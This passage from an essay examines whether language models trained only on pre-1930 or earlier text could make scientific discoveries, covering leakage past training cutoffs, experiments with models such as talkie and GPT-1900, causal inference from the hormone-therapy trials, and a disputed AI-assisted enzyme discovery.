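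Researchers have also tried to run such tests on modern models. In *AInstein*, Mishra, Sahu and colleagues rewrite landmark discoveries as puzzles without the technical terms and ask models to reconstruct the solutions. But a model that has read about a discovery may recognise it even in disguise. *Time Machine Experiments* (Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, 2026) warns that telling a modern model to pretend it is, say, 1900 does not reliably remove later knowledge, especially when that knowledge is only indirectly connected to the question. A vintage model is much closer to the nineteenth-century mathematician in Juggins's thought experiment, who has only the books of the time.

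### Could a model from 1911 find general relativity?

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed the best-known version of the test. As *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) recounts, he asked whether a model trained only on text written by 1911 could work out general relativity, as Einstein had by 1915. General relativity explains gravity as the curvature of space and time.

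Much of what Einstein used to develop general relativity was in print by 1911. Urbain Le Verrier had reported in 1859 that Mercury's orbit shifts slightly more than Newton's theory allows, and Bernhard Riemann had worked out a geometry of curved spaces. Einstein himself had published special relativity in 1905 and argued in 1911 that gravity should bend starlight. A model with Hassabis's 1911 cutoff would therefore start with some of Einstein's progress in its training data, while one with a 1904 cutoff would have a much harder task. Success with the 1911 cutoff would still be impressive, because the main thing missing then was a concept nobody had formed.

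In *LLMs can't jump*, Zahavy (2026) uses the same theory to argue that language models cannot make Einstein's leap to new axioms. He thinks that finding patterns in data cannot explain a discovery for which there were few observations. A vintage model that produced general relativity would be a counterexample to his argument. None seems to have done so yet, but one researcher has tried something similar with an earlier cutoff.

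### A model from before 1900

Michael Hla describes his attempt in a 2026 blog post, *Machina Mirabilis*. He wanted to see whether a model that had read nothing written after 1900 could reach the physics of the next two decades. He built the model, GPT-1900, in stages:

1. He collected about 22 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of text from before 1900 and filtered out material that appeared to be later.
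2. He trained a model with 3.3 billion parameters on this collection, then gave it extra physics texts.
3. He fine-tuned it to answer questions, with help from modern language models.
4. He used reinforcement learning to improve its answers, with a modern language model as the judge.

Modern knowledge could enter at the third and fourth stages even if the filtering had been perfect, so the model's behaviour before those stages is cleaner evidence. That behaviour supports the original argument. GPT-1900 favoured classical concepts over the ones that later replaced them, and training on more physics appeared to strengthen this preference. The training score rewards this preference because classical physicists wrote the texts. Abreu and colleagues found that learning a subject from its specialists usually helps a model, but these specialists held the assumptions that turned out to be wrong.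 This is limited evidence from one small model, but it is hard to think of a more direct observation of a model acquiring a blind spot from specialists.

After the later stages, Hla gave the model four problems that classical physics could not solve. They concerned the radiation from hot objects, the electrons that light knocks out of metals, the behaviour of light for moving observers, and the relation between gravity and acceleration. He had partial successes. The model could generate text stating that light consists of definite amounts of energy, which is close to Einstein's 1905 proposal, and text suggesting that gravity and acceleration are equivalent within a small region, which was Einstein's starting point for general relativity.

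Hla doubted that such a small model was really reasoning, and there are two other reasons for caution. The first is that his prompts supplied the relevant observations and often listed the assumptions that might be wrong. Identifying these is a large part of the discovery. Max Planck had the Berlin measurements in 1900, but nobody had given him a short list of doubtful assumptions that included the continuity of energy, and for years afterwards he was reluctant to believe that energy really came in separate amounts. At best, then, GPT-1900 identified an error when someone asked it the right question.

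The other reason for caution is that the judge is a modern language model, trained on text written after physicists discovered that light comes in quanta. It may give higher scores to answers that lean toward that idea, and training then makes similar answers more likely, even if the judge writes nothing. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model produces 16 answers to each of 1,000 problems and the judge picks the best answer each time. Each choice can convey up to log₂ 16 = 4 bits of information, so the judge can pass on up to 4,000 bits, or 500 bytes, which is about the length of a short paragraph. Most of that information would probably concern grammar and relevance, but a hint that energy is not continuous requires very few bits.

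### talkie, a model from 1930

In April 2026, Levine and colleagues released talkie, a much larger vintage model with 13 billion parameters. They trained it on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931, including newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court decisions. They chose that cutoff because later works are still under copyright in the United States.

talkie's developers also trained a "modern twin" on text from the web, with the same design and the same amount of computation. talkie performed similarly to its twin on tests of language understanding and numeracy, but worse on tests of knowledge. About half of that gap disappeared when the developers removed questions that would have made no sense in 1930. They suspect that bad transcription and a different mix of subjects account for some of the rest. All of the old text had to be transcribed from printed pages. In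 their experiments, a model trained on text from conventional scanning software achieved only 30% of the performance of one trained on text transcribed by hand, for the same amount of computation. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to about 70%.

To find out how well talkie anticipates the future, Levine and colleagues measured how much nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events surprised it. The measure is closely related to the training penalty. If *p* is the probability the model gives to each successive piece of a description,

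bits per byte = Σ(−ln *p*) / (ln 2 × length in bytes).

A byte is roughly one letter, so a surprise of one bit per byte is about what a model would score by giving each correct letter a probability of one half. talkie's surprise rose after 1930, particularly for events of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. This is good evidence that talkie contains much less information about later decades. It is weaker evidence about whether talkie can predict events, because a description of a 1960s event is full of names and words that did not exist in 1930, and these would raise the surprise even if the model had predicted the event.

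talkie's own forecasts are a mixture. According to The Decoder, it answered that a second world war was unlikely because "the madness of 1914-1918 has passed away". It also warned of possible conflict between China and Japan, and Japan did invade Manchuria in 1931. For 2026, talkie predicted that steamships would link London and New York in ten days. The fastest liners were already crossing the Atlantic in about five days in 1930. A likely explanation is that talkie has read many decades of old text as well as the newspapers of 1930, and nothing obliges its answer to reflect the most recent. A model with a 1930 cutoff is therefore not the same thing as a well-informed reader in 1930.

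Levine and colleagues tested whether vintage models could write programs in Python, a modern programming language that no writer in 1930 could have described. They showed the models a few short example programs and gave them 100 attempts at each new problem. The vintage models did far worse than models trained on the web, but they improved slowly as they got bigger. Every correct program was either a single simple line or a small change to one of the examples. In one case, the prompt included a function that encodes a message by moving each letter five places along the alphabet, and the model wrote the decoder by copying this function and changing a plus sign to a minus.

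Levine and colleagues think this success suggests some understanding of inverse functions. They may be right, although a model that copies an example and changes one symbol will sometimes be correct by luck in 100 attempts. The test shows that a vintage model can do a little with a subject that its training texts never covered. But the model learned the subject from examples in the prompt and did not have to reject any belief found in its training texts, so the test is very different from the ulcer case.

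In its April announcement, the team promised a more powerful model, comparable to OpenAI's GPT-3, which it hoped to release in the summer of 2026. The team does not seem to have released it. In June, talkie-lm's *talkie 13b* collection listed only 13-billion-parameter models, and in September Yakura and colleagues still described talkie as one of the largest vintage models. The team estimates that it could collect well over a trillion tokens of historical text, which it thinks would be enough to train a model that matches the original ChatGPT.

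### How later knowledge gets in

A vintage model is a useful test only if it lacks later knowledge. *Leakage* is knowledge from after the cutoff that enters the model through its data, its later training or its judges, and talkie has some. When asked who was president of the United States in 1936 and what he had done, it named Franklin Roosevelt, who first won the presidency in 1932, and listed several of his laws, some with the wrong dates. The announcement attributes this knowledge to an earlier, smaller version in one place and to the 13-billion-parameter model in another. Either way, the larger model has also learned some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany.

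So the same model contained details of a second world war, yet answered that one was unlikely. Asking a model about the future is evidently a poor way to find out what information it contains. Levine and colleagues describe vintage models as "contamination-free by construction", but that is true only if later text was successfully kept out of the training data.

Leakage has many possible sources. A library may have catalogued a modern edition under its original date, or an editor may have added an introduction to an old book. Modern transcription software, which uses language models to read difficult pages, is more accurate than the older kind but sometimes inserts modern facts. Conversation training is another source. Levine and colleagues built their first training examples from etiquette manuals, cookbooks and similar works, but they then used one Claude model as a judge and another as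 a conversation partner. After training with the judge, an earlier version of talkie wrote in the style of internet lists. Presumably a judge could pass on modern ideas, such as quantum physics, in the same way.

Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, did more to keep modern influence out. They trained TypewriterLM, a model with 7.24 billion parameters, on 54 billion tokens of text dated between 1700 and 1913, nearly all of it from books in Harvard's libraries. When they trained it to answer questions, they accepted an answer only if its words came from a historical source passage, apart from a short list of common words such as "the". They still used modern models to help write some of the questions and choose which examples to keep.

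Researchers checked the cutoff by asking TypewriterLM and other vintage models about 1,744 events from Wikipedia's timelines. The other models included Mr. Chatterbox, trained on Victorian English, and TimeCapsule, trained on text from 1800 to 1875. A modern model marked the answers by two standards. The looser standard required some correct information that was not in the question, and the stricter one also required the correct year.

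| Model | Cutoff | Events before cutoff: strict / loose | Events after cutoff: strict / loose |
|---|---|---|---|
| talkie | 1930 | 34.5% / 53.3% | 0.0% / 0.9% |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 6.2% / 20.3% | 0.1% / 0.6% |
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 5.6% / 13.5% | 0.0% / 0.2% |
| Mr. Chatterbox | 1899 | 0.2% / 1.2% | 0.0% / 0.1% |
| TimeCapsule | 1875 | 0.0% / 0.5% | 0.0% / 0.0% |

TimeCapsule showed the fewest signs of knowing about events after its cutoff, but it could hardly recall events from before the cutoff either. Luo and colleagues point out that the test can reveal leakage only in a model that can recall events at all. The test is also not very sensitive. It found no leaks in talkie by the strict standard, although talkie's developers had already found several.

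Luo and colleagues traced two of TypewriterLM's leaks, about the foundation of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the American Civil Rights Act of 1964, to volumes of long-running series. The library had catalogued these volumes under the year each series began, so the date filter let them through, and even the most careful later training could not have prevented the leaks.

### A cutoff for books without dates

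*Lüshi-1840* (Liu, 2026) describes how a cutoff can fail. Liu wanted a model of classical Chinese that stopped at 1840, but the available collections do not give publication dates. He first dated each book by the first dynasty name in its opening lines. This placed the collected works of Liang Qichao, who died in 1929, in the Liang dynasty of the sixth century. The resulting collection contained very little from after 1644, but it included some material from as late as the twentieth century.

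Liu exposed the problem by prompting the model with a list of emperors' reign names ending with the one in use in 1840. The model gave the highest probability to the first character of the next reign's name, which came into use in 1851.

For the second version, Liu had a modern language model classify more than 9,000 books by date, then deleted suspicious paragraphs and duplicates. He trained a model with 983 million parameters on the 12,262 books that remained. The same character fell from first place to 203rd among the model's guesses. Searches for the late names that his rules deleted found almost nothing, but he notes that this shows only that the rules had run. He found more later writing when he searched for signs that the rules did not use. One medical classic still had 2,741 notes by its 1924 editor, and at least four whole books may date from after 1840.

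Liu also used a more careful version of talkie's surprise test. He took a history of the Qing dynasty, compiled between 1914 and 1927, that describes events year by year, and divided his model's surprise at each period by that of a modern model. This allows for the possibility that some periods are simply harder to predict. He then compared the two periods:

(relative surprise at events after 1840) / (relative surprise at events up to 1820).

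The ratio was 1.38 for Liu's model and about 1.00 for modern ones. But models trained on other collections of old text, including his failed first version, also had ratios above 1, so a high ratio does not prove a cutoff. To find out what affects the ratio, Liu trained smaller models on different collections. Adding court records from after 1820 lowered the ratio from 1.33 to 1.16, and the models with and without those records began to differ in the 1820s, when the added records start. He concludes that the test measures how much of a period's source material a model was trained on and cannot establish an exact cutoff year. None of his tests on the finished model could detect the late material he had found in its training books.

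A surprise curve can show that a model was not trained on most of what people wrote after a certain date. But a single paragraph about relativity in a misdated journal might spoil a test of discovery without visibly changing the curve.

### How well do vintage models know their own period?

It seems reasonable to check whether a vintage model has absorbed the knowledge of its period before asking it to go beyond that knowledge. *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) contains 866 questions based on 187 texts from 1831 to 1930. Some call for facts or simple inferences. Others require the model to fill in a missing sentence or write what a particular kind of author might have written.

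The results depended on the scoring method. One version measured the probability that a model gave to the authentic answer and to several wrong ones. talkie did best on this version. It gave the highest probability to an authentic answer on 44% of the questions about knowledge and inference, compared with 34% for its modern twin. On the questions with a missing sentence or phrase, talkie scored 40% and the twin 18%.

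In the other version, the models had to write their own answers. The talkie model trained for conversation scored 23 out of 100 on knowledge and inference, while GPT-6 Astra scored 96. On the hardest task, writing a passage that would fit a given social setting, Astra still led by 71 to 33. These scores can't be compared directly with the multiple-choice scores, since picking the most likely of a few answers is easier than writing one. But together they suggest that talkie represents more about its period than it can put into an answer. A vintage model could likewise contain the beginnings of a discovery and be unable to express it.

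Given its high scores, Astra may be the better choice for simulating a physicist of 1900 for most purposes. But it was trained on text about relativity, so it cannot show whether someone could have discovered relativity without reading about it. Underwood and colleagues also found that commercial models exaggerate the past, for instance by giving characters in nineteenth-century novels too many thees and thous.

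Fluent answers about unfamiliar things can look like insight. Grigorian and Yaghoobian (2026) report in *TimeCapsule* that their 1.2-billion-parameter model described a computer as a "hypertrophied lung". They value such answers as a way to explore how Victorians might have understood the world. An analogy that happened to resemble a later theory would not be a discovery either. Human readers may not be reliable judges of this material. When Grigorian and Yaghoobian showed passages to two humanities scholars, each mistook about 40% of the genuine Victorian ones for machine-written text.

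Yakura and colleagues had 240 participants predict the moral judgements of either talkie or GPT-5.5, a modern OpenAI model. People tend to believe that past generations cared more about being good, and the participants who predicted talkie's judgements held this belief less strongly afterwards. Two of the conditions that Yakura and colleagues set for such experiments also apply to discovery. The cutoff must apply to the whole system that people use, including its prompts, search tools and safety filters. Researchers also need a fair comparison, but no available model differs from a vintage one only in its cutoff. Even talkie's modern twin learned from cleaner text on different subjects.

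### Weak evidence in both directions

No vintage model seems to have made a discovery in the strongest sense, which requires raising the matter unprompted and on good grounds. This is weaker evidence against the possibility than it may seem, because today's vintage models are poor at much easier tasks. Luo and colleagues gave several of them a multiple-choice test of school science. On the harder questions, most of which have four options, GPT-1900 scored 24% before its conversation training, no better than guessing. TypewriterLM scored 28% and talkie 36%, compared with 52% for a small modern model. Some of the difference comes from the unfamiliar modern wording of such tests, but a model at this level would probably fail to find relativity even if the evidence for it were obvious from the books.

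Success would not mean much at present either. A model that gives the right answer may have discovered it, read it in a misdated volume, learned it from a judge or picked it up from a hint in the prompt. An example with invented numbers shows why neither success nor failure should change anyone's mind much. Suppose a small model would make a certain discovery 1% of the time if old text contains enough information for it, and that leakage or a hint produces the right answer 4% of the time whether or not the text is sufficient. The model then succeeds about 5% of the time if the text is sufficient and 4% of the time if it isn't. A success multiplies the odds that the text is sufficient by 5/4, or 1.25, and a failure multiplies them by 95/96, or about 0.99.

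Cleaner data would make a success stronger evidence. If leakage and hints produced the answer only once in 1,000 attempts, a success by the same small model would multiply the odds that the old text was sufficient by about 11. Failures would still provide almost no evidence until the model became more capable. If a stronger model could make the discovery half the time when the text was sufficient, a single failure would roughly halve those odds. However, capability and leakage tend to grow together, because a bigger model needs more old text, which is harder to check, and memorizes more of any newer text that leaks in.

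talkie's modern twin could help to interpret a failure. Researchers could give both models the same physics problem. If the twin, which has probably read about general relativity many times, cannot explain the answer either, then talkie's failure says little about the books of 1930. If the twin can explain it and talkie can't, the missing knowledge becomes a more likely reason, although the quality of the text would still differ.

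There may also be better subjects for this test than physics before 1930. Hassabis's question concerns one of the hardest discoveries ever made, whereas the ulcer literature contained the right hypothesis and some of the evidence for it. A model trained on medical texts up to 1981 would be a fairer test of whether a model can overturn an accepted explanation by reading. Luo and colleagues mention earlier families of models with cutoffs from 1900 to 1963 and from 2000 to 2024, but none with a cutoff between 1963 and 2000.

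## What does acting in the world add?

A model that read everything published by 1981 might have suspected that bacteria cause ulcers, but somebody would still have had to check. In the ulcer case, contact with the world took several forms, which correct different errors.

The least demanding form of acting in the world is receiving new measurements. Bell Burnell's charts recorded a pulsar that nobody was looking for, and a system that only read the charts could have noticed the bursts. Choosing what to measure is more demanding, but sometimes necessary, because Palmer's method would have missed spiral bacteria in another thousand people too. A third form is intervening, which means changing something to see what happens. Warren and Marshall's biopsies showed that ulcers and the bacterium occurred together, but the bacteria might simply have thrived in stomachs that were already damaged.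 In 1984 Marshall drank a culture of the bacterium and his stomach became inflamed. Another intervention, clearing the infection with antibiotics, stopped ulcers from coming back.

### Seeing and doing

The computer scientist Judea Pearl uses a notation that distinguishes observing from intervening. P(disease | hormones) is the rate of disease among people who happen to take hormones. P(disease | do(hormones)) is the rate that would result if someone gave everyone hormones, whatever their other habits.

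Suppose, with invented numbers, that 5,000 women look after their health carefully and another 5,000 don't. Over ten years, 2% of the careful women and 6% of the others develop heart disease, whether or not they take hormones. But 80% of the careful women take hormones, compared with 20% of the others. Of the 5,000 women who take hormones, 140 (2.8%) develop heart disease, compared with 260 (5.2%) of the 5,000 who don't, so hormones appear to cut the risk nearly in half.

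Suppose instead that hormones do lower the risk from 5.2% to 2.8%, and that the women who take them are otherwise like those who don't. The records of hormone use and heart disease would be the same. This is the two-worlds argument again, but here the two worlds have the same measurements as well as the same books.

Observation can sometimes settle the matter. If researchers also recorded which women were careful, they could work out the effect of hormones within each group and then average over the groups. Writing *z* for whether a woman is careful,

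P(disease | do(hormones)) = Σ P(disease | hormones, *z*) P(*z*) = 0.02 × 0.5 + 0.06 × 0.5 = 4%.

The same calculation for women without hormones also gives 4%, so the apparent benefit disappears. But this works only if somebody thought to record *z* and no other difference between the women matters.

Acting can expose the mistake even when nobody has thought of *z*. If a health service gave hormones to all 10,000 women, it would expect 280 cases of heart disease and see 400. The original argument relies on this kind of failed prediction, which would show that something was wrong but not what. Giving hormones to a randomly chosen half would be more informative. About 4% of each half would develop heart disease, and because random assignment is unrelated to how the women live, the service could conclude that the hormones had no effect on heart disease.

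### Hormone therapy and women's hearts

Something close to this happened in medicine. In 1991 Meir Stampfer and Graham Colditz combined the published studies of women who took oestrogen after menopause. They estimated that these women's risk of coronary heart disease was 0.56 times that of women who did not take it. Nearly all the evidence came from observing women who had chosen, with their doctors, whether to take oestrogen.

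The Women's Health Initiative, a research programme funded by the US government, tested whether hormone therapy prevents heart disease. Researchers randomly assigned 16,608 women aged 50 to 79 to take either a placebo or oestrogen with a progestin. They stopped the trial in 2002, after an average of 5.2 years, because the breast cancer results had passed a safety limit and the overall harms exceeded the benefits. By then 164 women on hormones and 122 on placebo had developed coronary heart disease, or 37 and 30 cases a year for every 10,000 women. The hazard ratio, which compares the two rates over time, was 1.29, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.02 to 1.63. A companion trial of oestrogen alone, which reported in 2004, found no clear effect on heart disease.

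A language model trained on medical texts up to 1997 would almost certainly have learned that hormone therapy protects the heart. Those texts also contained some reasons for doubt. In 1985 the *New England Journal of Medicine* published two large studies with opposite results in the same issue. Diana Petitti and colleagues reported in the 1980s that women who took oestrogen also died less often from accidents, suicide and homicide, which the hormone was unlikely to prevent. A careful reader could have concluded that these women differed in other ways from women who didn't take it. But I don't see how any reader could have predicted the result of a trial from those texts, since much the same literature might have existed if hormone therapy had been modestly protective.

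Ordinary medical practice was no better at revealing the answer. At the rates in the trial, a doctor with 1,000 patients on hormones would expect 3.7 cases of heart disease a year instead of 3.0, a difference too small to notice. An AI system that advised a million women would have enough cases to detect it. But if the system learned by comparing women who took its advice with those who didn't, the comparison would again be unfair, because careful women would be more likely to take the advice.

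Later analyses complicated the result. The women in the trial were 63 on average when they joined, while women in the observational studies had typically started hormones around menopause. In 2007 Jacques Rossouw and colleagues combined the two trials and divided the women by time since menopause. The hazard ratio was 0.76 for women less than 10 years past menopause, 1.10 for those 10 to 19 years past it, and 1.28 for those 20 or more years past it. The confidence interval for the first group ran from 0.50 to 1.16, so the trials establish neither benefit nor harm to those women's hearts.

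In 2008 Miguel Hernán and colleagues reanalysed the Nurses' Health Study, one of the main observational sources, as if it were a trial. They compared women who started hormones with similar women who did not, and tracked their outcomes from then on. The hazard ratio over the whole period was 0.96, far from the earlier estimates. So part of the error came from how researchers had analysed their observations, and a better analysis of existing data could have removed it. This supports the case for systems that only read. However, Hernán and colleagues already knew the trial's result when they chose their method.

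### Learning from consequences

The leading case for letting AI systems learn by acting is *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025). Silver and Sutton object to training in which an expert judges what a system proposes, because the system can't find a better strategy if the expert fails to appreciate it. They want *grounded rewards*, which come from the consequences of an action. For example, a person who eats a cake and reports how it tasted supplies a grounded reward, but an expert who rates the recipe before anyone bakes it does not.

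They also address shared errors directly. A system trained on human reasoning 5,000 years ago, they say, might have explained physical events by spirits. A thousand years ago it might have appealed to God, and 300 years ago to Newton's mechanics. People got beyond each way of thinking by forming hypotheses, running experiments and revising their principles. Without similar contact with reality, they argue, a system, however sophisticated, will become "an echo chamber of existing human knowledge".

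The best example of success in "Welcome to the Era of Experience" is AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind program that does not act in the physical world. It started with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people, then generated 100 million more by working with a proof checker. Because this feedback is formal, like the results of AlphaGo Zero's games, AlphaProof is weak evidence about medicine or physics, where somebody has to decide what counts as success.

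*Experience Is More Than Reward*, a reply on a personal blog, is about which observations should become rewards and which should win when two conflict. Silver and Sutton suggest that a neural network could combine signals according to the user's goal, and that users could correct it by saying how satisfied they are. The post objects that they do not explain how this would work. It also points out that language can carry new observations and disagreements to a system while it is acting, so a system can learn from experience without giving up text.

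Hormone therapy shows why the choice of reward matters. Silver and Sutton imagine a health assistant whose reward combines measurements such as resting heart rate and hours of sleep. Hormones relieve hot flushes, which disturb many women's sleep, and the randomised PEPI trial found in 1995 that they improved women's cholesterol. An assistant rewarded for better sleep and better cholesterol would have learned to recommend hormones, even though every measurement it received was accurate. To learn how hormones affect heart attacks, it would have needed a reward that counted heart attacks, and it would have had to wait several years for the results.

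The history of ideas also supports their case less than it seems to. People who explained events by spirits hunted, farmed and built boats, and suffered severely for their mistakes. They learned a great deal about boats, but most of them kept believing in spirits, presumably because few of their failures depended on whether spirits existed. A person or system corrects a belief after a wrong prediction only if the belief helped produce the prediction and they attribute the error to that belief rather than to something else.

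### Learning to experiment by reading

Acting and reading are also less separate than the contrast between "human data" and "experience" suggests. In *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) asked whether a system could learn how to experiment purely by imitating records of other experimenters. They quote Pearl's argument that a system that only fits observed data, with no reference to anything outside the data, can never get beyond association.

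In their simplest test, five variables called A to E influenced one another in a pattern that changed from one episode to the next. An expert program first set each variable in turn to see what else changed, then used the results to push a chosen variable as high as possible. The researchers trained an agent to copy the expert's actions. D had no effect on E in any training episode. They then put the agent into new episodes where E depended most strongly on D. The agent carried out the experiments, discovered the dependence and used it, earning close to the best possible reward. Its choices matched the expert's strategy better than they matched simpler rules, such as following correlations.

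The agent had therefore learned a method that could overturn a regularity found in all its training data. This is an encouraging sign that AI systems could discover errors all humans share, but the method failed when the agent could only watch during the test instead of intervening.

Lampinen and colleagues also tested Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters trained only to predict text. In each puzzle, a hidden rule based on colour, shape or texture determined which object earned a reward. The model saw four worked examples in which the answer was always one of two of these properties. It could then use experiments to solve puzzles where the answer was the third property, but only if the examples included explanations or reasoning. Internet text contains many such explanations, in scientific papers and in people's accounts of fixing faulty programs. Lampinen and colleagues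 point out that the results of an experiment are still experimental evidence when someone else reads about them.

So Pearl's restriction does not fully apply to a text-only model, which can learn from the Women's Health Initiative as well as anyone if its training data include texts from after 2002.

These agents could not add a variable to the list. In a harder version of the test, there were ten variables, and a signal marked the five that were relevant. The agent learned to experiment on exactly those five, including in combinations it had never seen. Lampinen and colleagues present the signal as a stand-in for a scientist's knowledge of the field. Such knowledge usually makes experiments more efficient by narrowing what to test, but it occasionally misleads by leaving out a variable that matters. A gastroenterologist giving the same kind of signal for ulcers in 1950 would have marked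 acid and stress, and an agent that followed it perfectly would have experimented only on those two.

### An unnoticed pattern in public data

AI systems have since moved from puzzles to biology. *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, by Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues, cites earlier work in which laboratory experiments confirmed AI-generated drug candidates and hypotheses, and in which agents planned and carried out chemical syntheses. In most such projects people choose the question. In Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design*, for example, staff picked 15 targets and Claude models designed proteins to attach to them, with little human involvement after the first prompt. More than 20% of the designs worked overall, with rates for individual targets ranging from 0% to 90%. Whether a protein attaches to its target doesn't depend on anyone's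 opinion, so these results are real feedback from the world, but they can't show that a target was a poor choice.

Yoon and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, left the question more open. They wanted new examples of reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA and that biologists use in many laboratory techniques. Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* reports that they asked Claude to search a huge database for "interesting new examples". They also supplied five known ones, according to the journalist Carl Zimmer, in *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?*

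Infobae's *Una IA encontró algo nuevo dentro de un virus* (2026) reports that the search involved 949 sessions over 21.5 hours. According to Business Today's *Claude finds novel enzyme in DNA*, the agents identified more than 200,000 reverse transcriptases, examined about 3,500 of them closely and selected 20. An agent noticed a row of repeated DNA sequences, each about 200 letters long, beside one of the genes in viruses that infect bacteria. A second gene of unknown purpose sits alongside the repeats. The agent counted the repeats, measured the gaps between them, searched the literature for earlier descriptions and sent a report to the scientists.

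The repeats resemble those of CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that biologists adapted to edit genes. Nobody knows yet what the new system does. Anthropic's human scientists did all the laboratory work, which has so far shown that the repeats produce a set of short RNA molecules. The study had not been peer reviewed when Anthropic announced it on 23 September. Aaron Engelhart, a geneticist at the University of Minnesota, told reporters that the results were very interesting but did not demonstrate gene editing.

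One of the genomes had been public since September 2021. The team that published it had identified the enzyme but, according to Infobae's report on Anthropic's study, had not described the repeats or the partner gene. This looks like an omission that everyone in the field shared for five years until a system corrected it by examining measurements people already had. The agents only chose which existing data to examine, and people intervened afterwards.

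### The Copenhagen group's account

A few days later Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist who did his doctorate at the University of Copenhagen, said he and his colleagues had been studying the same systems for four years. He told Zimmer he first came across the enzymes in 2022. A company he advised included them in a patent filing in 2023, and his group nicknamed them "jumbotrons", after the "jumbo" viruses that carry them. He says the group had found the repeats and the partner gene more than a year before Anthropic's announcement. They had not published these findings, but they had used Claude throughout, and Mestre had given it drafts of his dissertation and of a paper about the enzymes.

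He was also struck by a similarity in method. Anthropic's agents had retrieved the raw data from a 2022 experiment that measured the RNA of these viruses during an infection, and used them to show that the repeats were active. His group had analysed the same data a year earlier and had shared that analysis with Claude too.

Anthropic replied that it knew of no published work describing the system, that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations, and that its biologists had no access to them. Mestre does not accuse the company of taking his work deliberately, and says he can't show that it did. He told CNN that he now thinks it more plausible that the search relied on more prior knowledge and human direction than the phrase "autonomous discovery" suggests. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) claims "only high-level direction from our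 scientists". Ilya Finkelstein of the University of Texas at Austin noted that four of the paper's six authors are senior molecular biologists.

In one test, Anthropic pasted the raw DNA into a prompt and asked seven of its models to describe the system. The four most capable models detected the repeats in at least 90% of attempts, so an agent could plausibly notice them without outside help, just by reading the sequence. The test doesn't explain how the search selected this enzyme out of 200,000, and if Mestre's drafts had somehow entered the training data, all the recent models might have benefited. An outside examination of the full prompts and session records would help more than further statements from either side.

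Even on the company's own account, calling this a collective blind spot would be an exaggeration. The repeats were missing from the published literature, but Seth Shipman, a bioengineer in San Francisco, told Zimmer that many people in the field knew about the systems and had been discussing them with Mestre for years. Specialists may know things long before they write them down. A text-only model misses that knowledge, and so does anyone who searches the literature to check whether a model's finding is new.

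There is independent evidence that a machine can find this sort of pattern. In the same week as Anthropic's announcement, a group that included Stanford researchers reported using a model trained only on DNA to find similar repeats beside a different family of enzymes.

### Was action what Einstein needed?

If the argument about acting is right, better measurements should have driven the great changes in theory. Zahavy thinks general relativity is a counterexample. Before 1915, Newton's theory of gravity had only one known discrepancy, in Mercury's orbit, and astronomers attributed it to an undiscovered planet they called Vulcan. Experiments had also confirmed to about one part in a billion that gravity accelerates all bodies equally. A system trained to reduce its prediction errors would have had almost no error to reduce, and adding a planet would have been easier than replacing Newton's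 theory.

Einstein started instead from a thought experiment. A man falling from a roof would not feel his own weight, and a physicist in a closed box accelerating through empty space would see dropped objects fall just as they do on Earth. Einstein concluded that gravity and acceleration are locally the same. Zahavy believes that a language model could plausibly have derived the rest of the theory from this and Einstein's other assumptions. He also thinks that an AI system could have spotted the conflict between Newton's absolute time and the constant speed of light, but could not have arrived at the new assumption.

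On this account, a system that could run experiments might have done no better than one that could only read. The measurements that distinguished Einstein's theory from Newton's, such as those of starlight bending during an eclipse, came only after someone had the theory and knew what to look for. Stanford's problem of unconceived alternatives therefore affects experiments as well as reading.

But measurement plays a larger part in Zahavy's own history than in his conclusion. Centuries of deliberate and increasingly precise experiments established that bodies fall at the same rate, which the thought experiment depends on. Measurements did not suggest Einstein's idea, but they helped him reject a wrong version of it. By the summer of 1915 he knew that his draft theory gave the wrong orbit for Mercury, which was one of his reasons for abandoning it. When the corrected equations gave the right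 orbit in November, he had good evidence that he was on the right track.

Zahavy's remedy is also a form of action, although it takes place in a simulation. He wants AI systems to have a "world model" that predicts the effects of their interventions, so that a system could cut the cable of an imaginary lift and see what happened. It is hard to see how this would lead to new physics. In a simulator built on Newton's laws, objects in the accelerating box would fall exactly as they do on Earth, as any physicist in 1900 would have expected. Einstein's achievement was to treat this familiar coincidence as a clue, and a simulator can reproduce the coincidence without leading the system to do the same.

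### Blind spots built into the experiment

The people who design an experiment can build their assumptions into it. According to Yoon and colleagues, biologists normally search DNA databases with programs that collect relatives of a known system and sort them by features chosen beforehand. These programs miss anything unusual outside those features, however much data they process. Yoon and colleagues hoped that a language model reading the sequences directly would be less restricted.

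A model could detect the repeating pattern in the DNA as long as it read the sequences. In another version of Anthropic's test, the models received the same DNA in files, with a set of analysis tools. Infobae reports that one model's detection rate fell as low as 32%. In 39% of those attempts, it never looked at a stretch of DNA long enough to contain more than one repeat. The tools gave the model more ways to act on the data, and it used them to answer the questions they were designed for.

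## Does the argument hold for moral errors?

A shared moral error may be the hardest kind of shared error to correct, because nobody can count wrongness the way researchers counted heart attacks to show that hormone therapy does not protect the heart. Such errors may also be common. The philosopher Evan Williams (2015), in *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe*, argues that our society is probably committing some terrible wrong without knowing it.

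### Two reasons to expect a hidden wrong

Williams uses "our society" to mean the liberal West, and the United States in particular. He calls a wrong a moral catastrophe if it is serious and large in scale, and if many people share responsibility for it. His first argument is that if nearly every other society has had serious moral blind spots, ours probably does too. The Romans were proud of having abolished human sacrifice, yet they owned slaves and crucified people. Williams suspects that many crusaders and colonisers also sincerely thought they were doing right, although he admits he is not a historian. He adds that the first generation to get everything right would probably have parents who got nearly everything right, but his own parents grew up with racial segregation.

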